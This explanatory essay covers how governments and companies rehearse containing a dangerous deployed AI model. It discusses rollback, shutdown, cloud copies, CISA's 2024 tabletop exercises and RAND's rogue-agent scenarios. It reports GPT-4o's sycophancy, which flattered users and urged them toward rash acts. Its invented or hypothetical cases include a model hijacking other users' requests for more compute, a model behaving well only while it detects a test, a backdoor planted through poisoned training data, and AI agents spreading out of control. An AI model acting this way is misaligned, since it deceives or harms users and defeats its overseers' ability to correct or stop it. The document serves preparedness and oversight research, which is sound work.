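# Crisis exercises for containing a dangerous deployed AI model

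## What it takes to contain a deployed model, and how that can be rehearsed

Crisis exercises for AI are rehearsals of what governments and companies would do if an AI model already in public use turned out to be dangerous. They concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, that have been deployed, meaning that people or programs outside the development team can use them. The response aims at containment, which means stopping or limiting the harm a model does by restricting it, replacing it with an earlier version or shutting it down. Most exercises so far have been discussions among officials, without an actual model to practise on.

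Developers test their models before release, but the tests miss some problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mild case in unusual detail. In April 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and endorse whatever they feel, and it went ahead with the update. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post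 on the episode.

The same sequence could occur with a model that helps people design pathogens or break into computers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives reasons to expect it. Testers cannot try every use, some harms arise only when a model meets other systems or determined attackers, and a deceptive model might behave well for as long as it detects a test. A model can also become more capable after release without any change by its developer, because users attach tools to it or find better ways of prompting it. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use, but keeps the same model that passed its checks. Programs that run the model as an autonomous agent, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, now run without a break, and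 journalists find a political opposition using them to destabilise a small country's government.

### From the first sign to restored service

Published plans divide the response into different stages. O'Brien and colleagues use four (preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, recovery and follow-up), adapted from US government guidance on computer security incidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats detecting and verifying a threat as separate steps, and does the same for containing and neutralising it. Combining these plans gives six steps after a bad release: detect the danger, judge its cause, decide what to do, act, confirm that the action worked, and restore service.

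O'Brien and colleagues list several ways to detect a problem: repeated testing of released models, automatic screening of what users ask and what the model answers, complaints from customers, findings by outside researchers, and the news. Automatic screening produces more alerts than analysts can read, and a team that sees mostly false alarms comes to expect them. If the team raises the threshold for an alert, it may miss an attacker who spreads a campaign over weeks. Experts do not agree on the best warning signs of loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop it, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. They add that detection rests mainly on tests before release and on developers'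 own monitoring, which outsiders rarely check.

Someone then has to work out whether the alert is a real incident, an approved security test or a false alarm. If it is real, the remedy depends on the cause. In another case invented by O'Brien and colleagues, about 15 per cent of requests to a week-old model return answers unrelated to the question between one and two in the morning, and the share climbs to about 30 per cent over the next hour. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. Analysts notice that the stray answers all concern biology and conclude by five o'clock that someone has hacked the service. Later tests show that one running copy of the model, which a user had told to develop a universal antiviral drug, had been hijacking other people's requests to obtain more computing power. If an outsider had been responsible, the company might have fixed the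 vulnerability and carried on. Instead, it keeps the model off and refuses to bring back earlier versions until it knows whether they could do the same.

In that case, the automatic limit trips when users mark 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, but only about one bad answer in ten reaches a person who could mark it. The rest go straight into other software. If the 3 per cent is a share of all answers, including those no user sees, up to 30 per cent of answers may have to be bad before the limit trips.

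Someone needs the authority to decide, and an agreed point at which to use it. Planners call that point an escalation threshold, a condition set in advance that turns an incident into a formal crisis. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale that might form part of one. It grades incidents by how badly they affect people and how hard the harm is to interrupt. O'Brien and colleagues set out options for assigning authority without choosing among them. A company can automate a response where people would be too slow, or let any of several people stop the service, as Toyota lets any worker on a production line pull a cord to stop the line. In the antiviral case, the chief executive and the head of information security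 are both asleep, and the leader of the security team orders the shutdown alone. The playbook, a written plan of who does what in a given kind of emergency, allows this.

Gruetzemacher would match the response to the kind of threat. Circuit-breakers that act automatically and reset quickly suit accidents, such as automated systems interacting faster than people can follow. An AI system that works against its operators will adapt to whatever they do, so for this threat Gruetzemacher prefers a planned series of increasingly drastic measures. A person would authorise each measure and keep it in force until someone had verified the result.

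The next step is to confirm that the action worked, which is easy to leave out of a plan because it feels like part of the action. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status notice, describes a real example from that summer, when technical faults degraded the answers of its Claude models. Anthropic reported on 12 September that it had put a fix in place for each known cause. It then kept monitoring and declared the incident resolved on 17 September.

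Gruetzemacher points out that if operators lift containment and restore service while the threat remains, they return to the conditions they started from. A hostile system might, for instance, have left dormant copies on other devices. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for redeploying a model that has shown it can fail catastrophically, with outside auditors involved in the testing. They accept that some models may never return to service.

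### What a developer can change after release

A deployment correction is any change a developer makes to a model's access or functions after release to reduce danger. O'Brien and colleagues describe a range of these corrections, which a developer can combine. They all depend on customers reaching the model through the developer's own servers, usually via an API, the interface a customer's software uses to send requests.

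A company can limit who uses a model by blocking named accounts or network addresses, or by shutting out everyone except an approved list, which might include hospitals, emergency services and outside auditors. Both methods require the company to know who its users are. Paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but identifying the people who use a customer's app is much harder and takes identity checks and data-sharing agreements arranged beforehand. A company that cannot sort its users may have to cut them all off. Anthropic did this with two of its models in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that restricting use by nationality alone proved too difficult.

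A developer can limit a model's functions, which keeps customers connected but leaves them with a weaker model. It can filter dangerous answers, stop the model from browsing the web or running other software, withdraw customers' ability to retrain it, or shorten the amount of text it can take in at once. Each limit has drawbacks. For example, if the developer shortens the text limit, any request that exceeds it will fail. A developer may also try to train the dangerous ability out of the model, but that takes time and fresh testing, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the most common method, training on human feedback, only steers a model away from dangerous answers and leaves the ability in place. They also list bans on high-stakes applications, which a company can enforce only if it knows what its customers are using the model for.

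Volume limits cap the number of prompts, users or applications. They are fairly easy to implement, since the developer mainly has to count requests and refuse those above the cap. Customers who use the model lightly may not notice, but those who run agents around the clock will have their work stop partway. A cap helps against harms that depend on quantity, such as mass-produced disinformation, but does little against harms that need only one answer, such as the design of a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filters for those.

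In their paper, rollback, which means replacing a deployed model with an earlier version, is chiefly a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service. It requires an older version that is ready to run at full load and doesn't have the same fault. It can also be slow. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Customers lose the newer version's improvements, and software they have tuned to that version may stop working properly.

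Full shutdown can include taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying its files, and forbidding its return until an independent review approves. Taking the model off the market is technically simple for a developer that controls all the copies. But shutdown disrupts customers more than any other correction, because every product built on the model breaks unless it has a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could cause deaths in some industries. They recommend that developers and critical customers agree beforehand on substitutes, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also recommend that contracts permit emergency withdrawals, so that a company doesn't restore a dangerous model to keep a promise of uninterrupted service.

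The longer a model has been in service, the more a company and its customers lose when it is withdrawn. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. When a company withdraws an established model, a competitor that keeps a similar one running may pick up the business. The company therefore has a reason to wait for better evidence, so the decision takes longer.

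### Copies outside the developer's control

Many customers rent a model from a cloud company instead of using it on its developer's servers, which can put several of the six steps outside the developer's control. According to AWS's *Data protection*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, Amazon copies the model provider's software into accounts that Amazon owns and operates, one for each provider in each region where Bedrock is available. The provider has no access to those accounts and cannot see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers.

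Customers have good reasons to want that privacy, but in an emergency the developer cannot look for signs of misuse on Bedrock and has to rely on Amazon's abuse detection. It also cannot switch off the copies itself. It has to ask Amazon to do so, then rely on Amazon to confirm that they are off in every region. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers and cloud companies write a joint playbook that sets out who informs whom and who may act. They expect cloud companies to be able to remove a model entirely, but finer changes, such as disabling one function, may still require the developer.

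The 2025 faults in Claude show that one fault can affect platforms to very different degrees and be fixed on each at a different date. One of the faults sent requests to the wrong kind of server. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, it affected 16 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August, but never more than 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's cloud service, Vertex AI. Anyone watching only the cloud platforms could easily have missed it. Anthropic deployed a repair on 4 September. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues*, a summary of the company's account, says the repair was complete on Vertex AI on 16 September and on Bedrock on 18 September. If that is right, the work on Bedrock ended a day after the status notice listed the incident as resolved.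 The fault reduced quality and hardly affected cloud customers, so the two-week delay is weak evidence of how fast the companies would move in a crisis.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot withdraw it. The maker can take down the official download page and publish a safer version, but copies already on other people's machines keep working, and their owners can remove the safeguards. The maker cannot impose any of the corrections above on those copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Problems are also harder to detect because people can use and modify the model unmonitored, as Somani and colleagues observe.

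Cloud companies could still provide a partial remedy by finding and stopping dangerous copies on their own machines, since running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware, most of which they own. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to shutting down the servers behind an illegal website. It would work against large public services but not against anyone with enough private hardware to run a single copy. They also say that the ability to trace an incident to a particular cloud customer still needs work.

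The limit also applies to closed models. A theft or leak can suddenly turn a closed model into an open one. In another of the paper's invented cases, users of a leaked model find ways around the filters on a more capable closed model faster than its developer can patch them. The developer withdraws the closed model completely. It decides against keeping approved customers connected because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

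### Where the hours go

A simple calculation shows which of the steps deserves most attention. Suppose that a model does harm at a steady rate from its release until someone confirms that it has stopped. Then

total exposure = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to confirm).

The decision time here includes the time spent judging the cause. Counting the confirmation time as exposure is a cautious assumption. The switch may have worked at once, but the company cannot know that until somebody has checked.

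In a hypothetical case, a model gives 100 harmful answers an hour. The company takes 6 hours to notice, 14 to decide what to do, half an hour to switch the model off and 1 hour to confirm that it is off.

| Invented case | Detect | Decide | Switch off | Confirm | Total hours | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 6 | 14 | 0.5 | 1 | 21.5 | 2,150 |
| Switch ten times faster | 6 | 14 | 0.05 | 1 | 21.05 | 2,105 |
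| Decision in half the time | 6 | 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 14.5 | 1,450 |
| Decision in two hours | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 950 |

Engineers who cut the switch-off time from thirty minutes to three prevent about 2 per cent of the harm, while managers who reach the decision in seven hours instead of fourteen prevent about a third. If the rate of harm doubles every six hours, the faster switch-off prevents less than 6 per cent of the total and the faster decision about 60 per cent.

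The company can get much of this benefit without hurrying the decision if it limits use of the model while it deliberates. Suppose it caps use at a tenth of the normal volume one hour into its deliberations, and harm falls in proportion. The total drops to 845 harmful answers, even though the final decision still takes 14 hours. OpenAI took a similar interim step with GPT-4o. It changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday night, which removed much of the bad effect, and began the slower rollback the next day.

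That episode also suggests that the half-hour in the example may be too short, because OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours. Replacing 0.5 with 24 in the table raises the total to 45 hours, more than half of it spent on the action itself. A company that has never timed its own switch does not know whether it would take half an hour or a day.

### Four kinds of rehearsal

Emergency planners have long sorted exercises by how much of the real response they include. *Exercise Descriptions*, guidance from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), divides them mainly into those in which people discuss their response and those in which they carry it out.

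In a scenario workshop, participants consider possible futures and produce something together, such as a list of risks or a policy outline. Canada held one on AI in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, hosted by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry, according to *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI's account of the day by Cass-Beggs and da Mota. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what was said but not who said it.

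The organisers had prepared five scenarios for the year 2030, ranging in severity from one in which AI stops improving and simply spreads to one in which an AI system far more capable than people escapes all control. Two of the scenarios in between had variants according to who held the technology, so there were seven discussions. The group on the uncontrolled system expected events to move "much faster than decision makers could make decisions". Its members proposed "kill switches" for AI agents, isolated computer networks and stockpiles of supplies. They also discussed destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, and acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. In the closing session, participants asked for agreed measurements of AI progress, with set responses when a measurement passes a threshold. Several said such a mix of people had never discussed the subject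 together before.

The workshop provides thin evidence about containment, and the organisers offered it only as a starting point for discussion. The scenarios describe states of the world, not a particular model misbehaving on a particular day. Nobody had to choose between filtering a model and withdrawing it, or find out whom to call at Amazon. Participants recommended "kill switches" without specifying who would control them or what they would disconnect. The workshop does show what a well-placed group thought was missing in March 2025, and it is somewhat useful for a government to know that its own security officials expected to be too slow.

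In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles talk through their response to an invented crisis while a facilitator feeds them news. Nobody operates a real system. According to FEMA, the simplest tabletops keep the situation fixed while the group works through a list of problems, and more advanced ones change it with new messages along the way. Tabletops are good at exposing confusion about authority. Two agencies may each believe that the other would call the company, or the company's lawyers may turn out to need a day before anyone can sign. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's manual for exercises, advises telling participants that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". This encourages candour but also removes the pressure that slows real decisions. A group that agrees within forty minutes to shut down an imaginary model might not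 do so when the evidence is incomplete and paying customers would be affected, and the exercise does not test whether the shutdown would work.

In a wargame, opposing players' choices change what happens next. If a player acting as an official restricts a model, the player acting as the attacker might switch to an open-weight one. This can show that a plan depends on an opponent doing nothing, which a scripted tabletop may never reveal. However, the designers' rules or an umpire's judgement determine the consequences, and the manual specifies that games use no actual resources. A game therefore can't test whether a shutdown would really take the one hour its rules assume. A single game also follows only one of many possible paths.

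In a functional drill, staff carry out the real steps, such as switching off access, and are timed. FEMA's nearest term is "drill", meaning a test of one specific function within one organisation. FEMA's "functional exercise" is instead a real-time test of managers that usually simulates the movement of people and equipment. According to the manual, organisers measure a drill's results against set standards and learn whether staff can carry out a plan as designed. For a deployed model, staff might move a small share of live traffic to the previous version, withdraw a test model from every cloud platform, or revoke a set of accounts and then try to log in with them. Of the four types of exercise, only the functional drill can supply real figures for the last two terms of the exposure calculation, the time to act and the time to confirm.

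Those figures apply only to the conditions on the day of the drill. A rollback that works on 5% of the traffic may fail on all of it, and staff who know the date will be at their desks. An ordinary drill also begins with the order to act, so it leaves out detection and the decision, which took 20 of the 21.5 hours in the invented example. Organisers could include both by planting a false sign of danger in the monitoring system without warning the people on duty, then measuring the time from that moment until a second team confirms that the model can no longer be accessed. Such a test would need senior managers' consent and a reliable way to call it off before real customers lost service.

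## The US cybersecurity agency's exercises with AI companies, 2024

The US government held its first AI tabletop exercises with private companies in 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend government networks and essential services such as power and water, ran two that year through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership for planning with industry. It used them to write a playbook. The exercises dealt with security incidents involving AI systems and mainly tested how companies and agencies would share information about them.

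### Four hours in Reston

The first exercise took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and lasted four hours. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts attended. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 companies took part. CISA named 13 of them: the cloud and chip companies Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Nvidia; the model developer OpenAI; Cisco, IBM, Palantir and Palo Alto Networks; the training data supplier Scale AI; and four young AI security firms, Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence.

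The federal participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Departments of Defense and Justice, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Cyber National Mission Force, a military unit. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

OpenAI was the only company on CISA's list of participants known mainly for building frontier models. Google, Anthropic and Meta are not on the list, although CISA left some participants unnamed. Many participants worked in cybersecurity, and the scenario suited them.

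CISA withheld the exercise's details at the time but later posted the scenario on its website. The exercise had three modules and simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. A Palo Alto Networks executive described the scenario as the compromise of a critical AI system. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, told Axios that the exercise explored "threats we are seeing now" (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024).

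Participants had to work out what counts as an AI-related incident, what information they would need to share about one, and how companies and government could best work together. Defining an incident is difficult, and a company won't report an AI incident that it doesn't recognise as one. Romans told CyberScoop that an attacker might compromise an AI system itself, or that the system under threat might be one an AI had created. He said part of the work was agreeing on vocabulary, since some of the AI companies were new to this kind of cooperation.

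CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency's web page on the exercises, sets out four objectives:

- explore what information participants could share about incidents involving AI-enabled systems
- examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages
- find weaknesses in the response plans and information-sharing of companies and government
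- assess what federal agencies, industry and foreign partners need from one another

The second objective comes closest to covering containment, because a company describing its response procedures might well explain how it would take a system offline. But that description would only be evidence of what the company's staff believe they would do, as nobody timed them taking a system offline.

The clearest benefit that CISA reported was modest. Romans said the exercise helped the agency identify the right person to contact at each company during an AI incident, and helped the companies identify their contacts in government. Having those contacts could save hours if an analyst finds a dangerous fault on a Sunday evening, and the in-person exercise took only four hours.

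There is little other public evidence. CISA's announcement, issued the next day, mostly quotes participating companies praising the event. The agency's web page lists no after-action report (the organisers' written account of what an exercise showed) for either exercise. In a post for Cisco, a participant said the session had shown the need for quick and secure ways to share information, and for regular exercises. The participant also warned that attackers increasingly target the open-source models and software libraries that other companies use to build AI products.

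### Doubts about information-sharing

Lucas, who works in AI security, wrote *Thoughts*, an undated set of notes on a JCDC exercise. Lucas thought CISA had run the exercise well and should hold more, but that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve all at once. The companies involved may be one another's customers, suppliers and competitors. Government agencies also have different missions and legal powers, so a company might gladly tell the Defense Department something that it would hesitate to tell the Justice Department. Lucas suspected that the existing channels might be adequate, and that companies stay silent because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits.

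If Lucas is right, a better contact list will not help much, because knowing whom to call does not give a company a reason to call. A tabletop exercise is also a poor way to discover this reluctance, since a company risks nothing by disclosing an imaginary incident.

Lucas also questioned whether AI incidents need special treatment. Participants had told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system would require a different playbook from an ordinary hack. Lucas's first impression was that AI is a technique many fields will use, and that each field can adapt its existing procedures to it. This seems right for a stolen password or a hijacked server, whatever software the server runs, but it is less convincing when the model itself is the danger. After an ordinary break-in, a company can remove the intruder and restore a clean backup. If a model has a dangerous ability that its developer missed,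 there may be no intruder to remove, and the earlier version may have the same ability.

### The second exercise and the playbook

Scale AI hosted the second exercise later in 2024 at its new headquarters in San Francisco. According to Scale AI's account, which gives no exact date, more than 90 experts attended from the US government, finance, technology firms and leading AI companies.

CISA had planned this exercise around organisations that build AI into critical infrastructure, the systems a country depends on to function. Their presence made the exercise more realistic, because a bank or power company that runs a model inside its own software may notice strange behaviour before the developer does, and will be among the first to suffer if the developer switches the model off.

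These participants tested a draft of the playbook alongside the AI companies. In principle, this is a better use of a tabletop exercise than open discussion, because people working through an incident using a draft can find where it lacks the instructions they need next. When CISA published the final version, it said the two exercises had helped refine the playbook but did not say which parts had changed. About 150 specialists had contributed.

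CISA published the playbook in January 2025, slightly later than the end-of-2024 target. Its title had changed from the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook to the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. It guides organisations that develop, supply or use AI in reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems to CISA and its JCDC partners, who include other federal agencies, private companies and foreign governments. A checklist covers the information to send, from how someone first detected the problem to the technical analysis. The playbook also explains what CISA may do with a report.

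Following the playbook is voluntary, and any legal duty to report an incident would come from elsewhere. The playbook is meant to guide information sharing, explain the actions CISA might take, and raise awareness of AI security risks among infrastructure operators, but CISA did not list containing a dangerous model as one of its purposes.

A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. In a 2025 CyberScoop commentary, *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration, but trust is key*, Sam Kinch wrote that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had often taken weeks or months to pass threat reports from companies and local governments to partners such as the FBI and US Cyber Command. Kinch also recalled that after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel network, many companies worried that sharing details of incidents with federal agencies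 would expose their data or prompt action by regulators. The commentary offers no data on the delays, and Kinch was by then working for Tanium, a security software company, but had previously run a technical security team inside the department.

Delays of that length would be far longer than every other part of an emergency response. In the earlier hypothetical case of a model that gives 100 harmful answers an hour, a two-week wait for a report to reach the people able to stop it would add 33,600 harmful answers to the original 2,150. A developer that spots the problem itself avoids this wait. But if the first sign is a crime that the FBI is investigating or an attack that an electricity company notices, the developer may depend on this reporting chain.

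### How far the exercises tested containment

The 2024 exercises mainly addressed detecting a danger and judging its cause, two of the steps needed to contain a deployed model. A company can learn what to look for from another's warning, and companies that pool technical evidence can discover that several odd events have the same source. The exercises also let companies compare how they would respond. However, none of the four objectives requires a company to withdraw a model from public use, and neither CISA nor the participants who wrote about the exercises report that anyone had to decide whether to do so.

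In an attack scenario, the company that owns the AI system is a victim. The company and the government both want the attacker gone, and sharing information helps both. When the model itself is dangerous, the company is the source of the harm, and the best remedy may be to switch off a product that earns it money. Officials may want the model withdrawn while the company argues for a filter or another day of testing. The 2024 exercises offer little evidence about how that dispute would go or who would have the authority to settle it.

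The organisers could have set a harder test with the companies present in Reston. OpenAI, a model developer, was there with Microsoft and Amazon, two of the companies whose cloud services run other firms' models. The organisers could have announced that a model was giving dangerous answers and that copies were running in a partner's cloud. In that scenario, the developer could have sent its partner a complete and accurate warning within minutes and still not known who could disable the copies or how long that would take.

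An attack scenario can raise the same questions. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran a crisis exercise at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. In the scenario, described in ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), attackers poison a model's training data and later trigger a hidden backdoor. The organisations are again victims, including an airport and an AI supplier. But removing the attackers from the network would not repair a model already trained on poisoned data. Someone would have to find a version trained before the attack, or do without the model. An exercise could make players choose between these options and explain how they would know the older version was clean.

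### After the playbook

CISA called the playbook a "living document" and promised regular updates. It does not appear to have announced a revised edition or a third exercise since. In September 2025, eight months after publication, the agency's page on the exercises still described the playbook as forthcoming. The page offered the scenario for the first exercise but not the second.

President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models on 2 June 2026. According to Lawfare, the order told several agency heads, including the director of CISA, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the AI industry and infrastructure operators to find and patch vulnerabilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described the partnership as voluntary. The order encourages but does not require developers to give the government access to models before release.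 Patching vulnerabilities is useful, but it doesn't settle who would withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous after release.

On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it. But later that month CISA and the NSA led the writing of voluntary security guidance for frontier developers, which Johnson (2026) covered in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The guidance aims to keep models from escaping the closed environments in which developers test them, so it applies mostly before the public can use a model.

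CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force on 2 November. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026) cites experts who said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. The change also makes the 2024 exercises less useful, because the main benefit CISA claimed for the first exercise was that people knew whom to call. Staff change jobs, and a developer with an emergency in late 2026 could reasonably try JCDC, the clearinghouse or the task force. A short unannounced test, in which an official calls each company's emergency contact and each company calls the government's, would show whether the 2024 contact list still works.

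## US exercises on rogue AI agents and an AI-designed virus

The companies and agencies in CISA's exercises practised telling one another about an incident. The research organisation RAND has run exercises set later in a crisis, when the White House has heard the news and the president's most senior advisers must recommend a response. In one scenario, AI agents spread out of control through the world's computer systems, and in another, a virus generated with AI starts a pandemic. The players only talked through these crises, so the results are evidence of what people would want to do.

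### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND calls the series "Day After AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that some define as able to do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. "Day After" comes from an older RAND method for crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the current version works.

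Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the department and agency heads who advise the US president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned offices but need not imitate the people who hold them. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present, with similar politics and similar weaknesses in its computer systems.

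In the first of two turns, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, using invented intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, what it should do and what might follow. By the second turn, the situation has changed, usually for the worse. The expert briefs the players again, they make new recommendations, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their first ones. In some runs, players also consider what the country could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or make it less severe.

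Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts who watched the session then compare the notes from several runs and identify the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted and the playbooks players thought someone should write. The notetakers also record needs that the discussion implied but nobody stated, so a published list of "capabilities" can mix what players asked for with what the analysts inferred.

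The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups. By the time RAND published its first report on the series, it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 players per run, according to Girven, who works on the series at RAND. The web page of the group in charge, RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* by Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026), draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers European exercises that used the same method.

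Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. RAND reasons that governments are unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because its effects are so uncertain. It thinks policy is more likely to develop through crises, which officials can at least plan for.

The sessions are tabletop exercises, though RAND sometimes calls them games. The organisers write both turns beforehand, so what players recommend in the first turn doesn't change the second, and players don't find out whether their ideas would have worked. A group could recommend switching off every delivery robot in the country on day one and still hear, a week later in the story, that AI agents have taken over factories.

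### A cyberattack with no known culprit

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario opens in late 2025 or early 2026 with a huge cyberattack on the United States. The attack targets cyber-physical systems, which are machines and equipment controlled by software: driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. According to a fictional intelligence assessment, similar attacks have occurred around the world. The players do not learn who is responsible.

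A week later in the story, they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that no one controls these agents. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to act on their own, for example by taking over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

All four groups spent part of the first turn arguing about the culprit, because what they wanted to do depended on it.

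| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

The government could not do the first and third of these together, since it could hardly ask Beijing to help close down infected networks while rushing forces towards Taiwan. A wrong guess would also undermine the right response later. If a president mobilised against China and then learned that AI agents were to blame, he would need help from a government he had just threatened.

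Not knowing the culprit was a reason to wait, but the players were also unsure whether more attacks were coming, which made them favour more aggressive and disruptive action immediately.

An invented calculation shows how these two pressures trade off. Suppose the attack will do another 100 units of harm if the government does nothing. The right response prevents 80 units if it begins today, while the wrong one adds 50. Waiting a week for proof means that 30 units of harm occur in the meantime, after which the right response prevents 80 per cent of the remaining 70, or 56 units. If officials act today and their confidence in the culprit is p, then

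expected harm prevented = 80p − 50(1 − p).

This is more than 56 only when p is above about 82 per cent, so officials who are 60 per cent sure that China did it should wait. But if the agents spread so fast that 60 of the 100 units fall in the first week, waiting saves only 32 units and the threshold drops to about 63 per cent. The speed of spread depends on who is responsible, which the officials don't know.

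Smith and colleagues report that players could not decide whether to confront China or work with it, but looked for steps that made sense in either case. RAND calls these "no-regret" options. Players suggested strengthening the cyber defences of essential services and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

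Such steps reduce the losses from waiting. If they prevent 9 of the 30 units lost during the week in the first version of the calculation, waiting saves 65 units, and officials should then act early only if they are about 88 per cent sure. The label is not quite accurate, though. Cutting off a data centre is useful regardless of who launched the attack, but it also disconnects every business and hospital that relies on it. The players said they didn't know what side effects their emergency measures would have and asked for an analysis. Nobody had shown that the benefits would exceed the damage.

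### When the culprit turns out to be an AI

Once the players learned the culprit's identity, they stopped arguing about attribution, but they had few ways to act. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. That judgement deserves less weight because the organisers had written the agents' worldwide spread into the story, and it is not evidence that real agents could spread so far.

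All four groups said the United States would have to cooperate with other countries, including China. They thought a private channel to Beijing would help, provided the two governments had set it up and discussed the danger beforehand. Players also worried that China or another state might exploit the confusion, and they wanted ways to deter that, which would mean warning China while asking for its help at the same time.

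All four groups also wanted to attack the rogue agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which participants in Canada's Ottawa workshop had also suggested a few weeks or months earlier. Both sets of participants were well informed, yet they moved quickly from disconnecting a data centre to disabling electronics by force and proposed little in between.

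In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need its own AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks, and wanted a plan for developing it during an attack. This could easily conflict with a shutdown, because a frontier model needs large data centres, and an order to isolate suspect ones might remove computing power the defenders were counting on. Someone would have to decide in advance which data centres stay on and how to verify that they are not compromised.

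Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a trusted way to talk to companies and allies. Only two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought citizens might have to help, even by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

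### Finding the right switch

Every group wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected, but doubted that the government could. The players wanted to stop only the riskiest systems and leave the others running. This requires an inventory of which systems are in use and where, contacts at the companies that make and operate them, and a way to turn them off. The players did not believe the government had these things.

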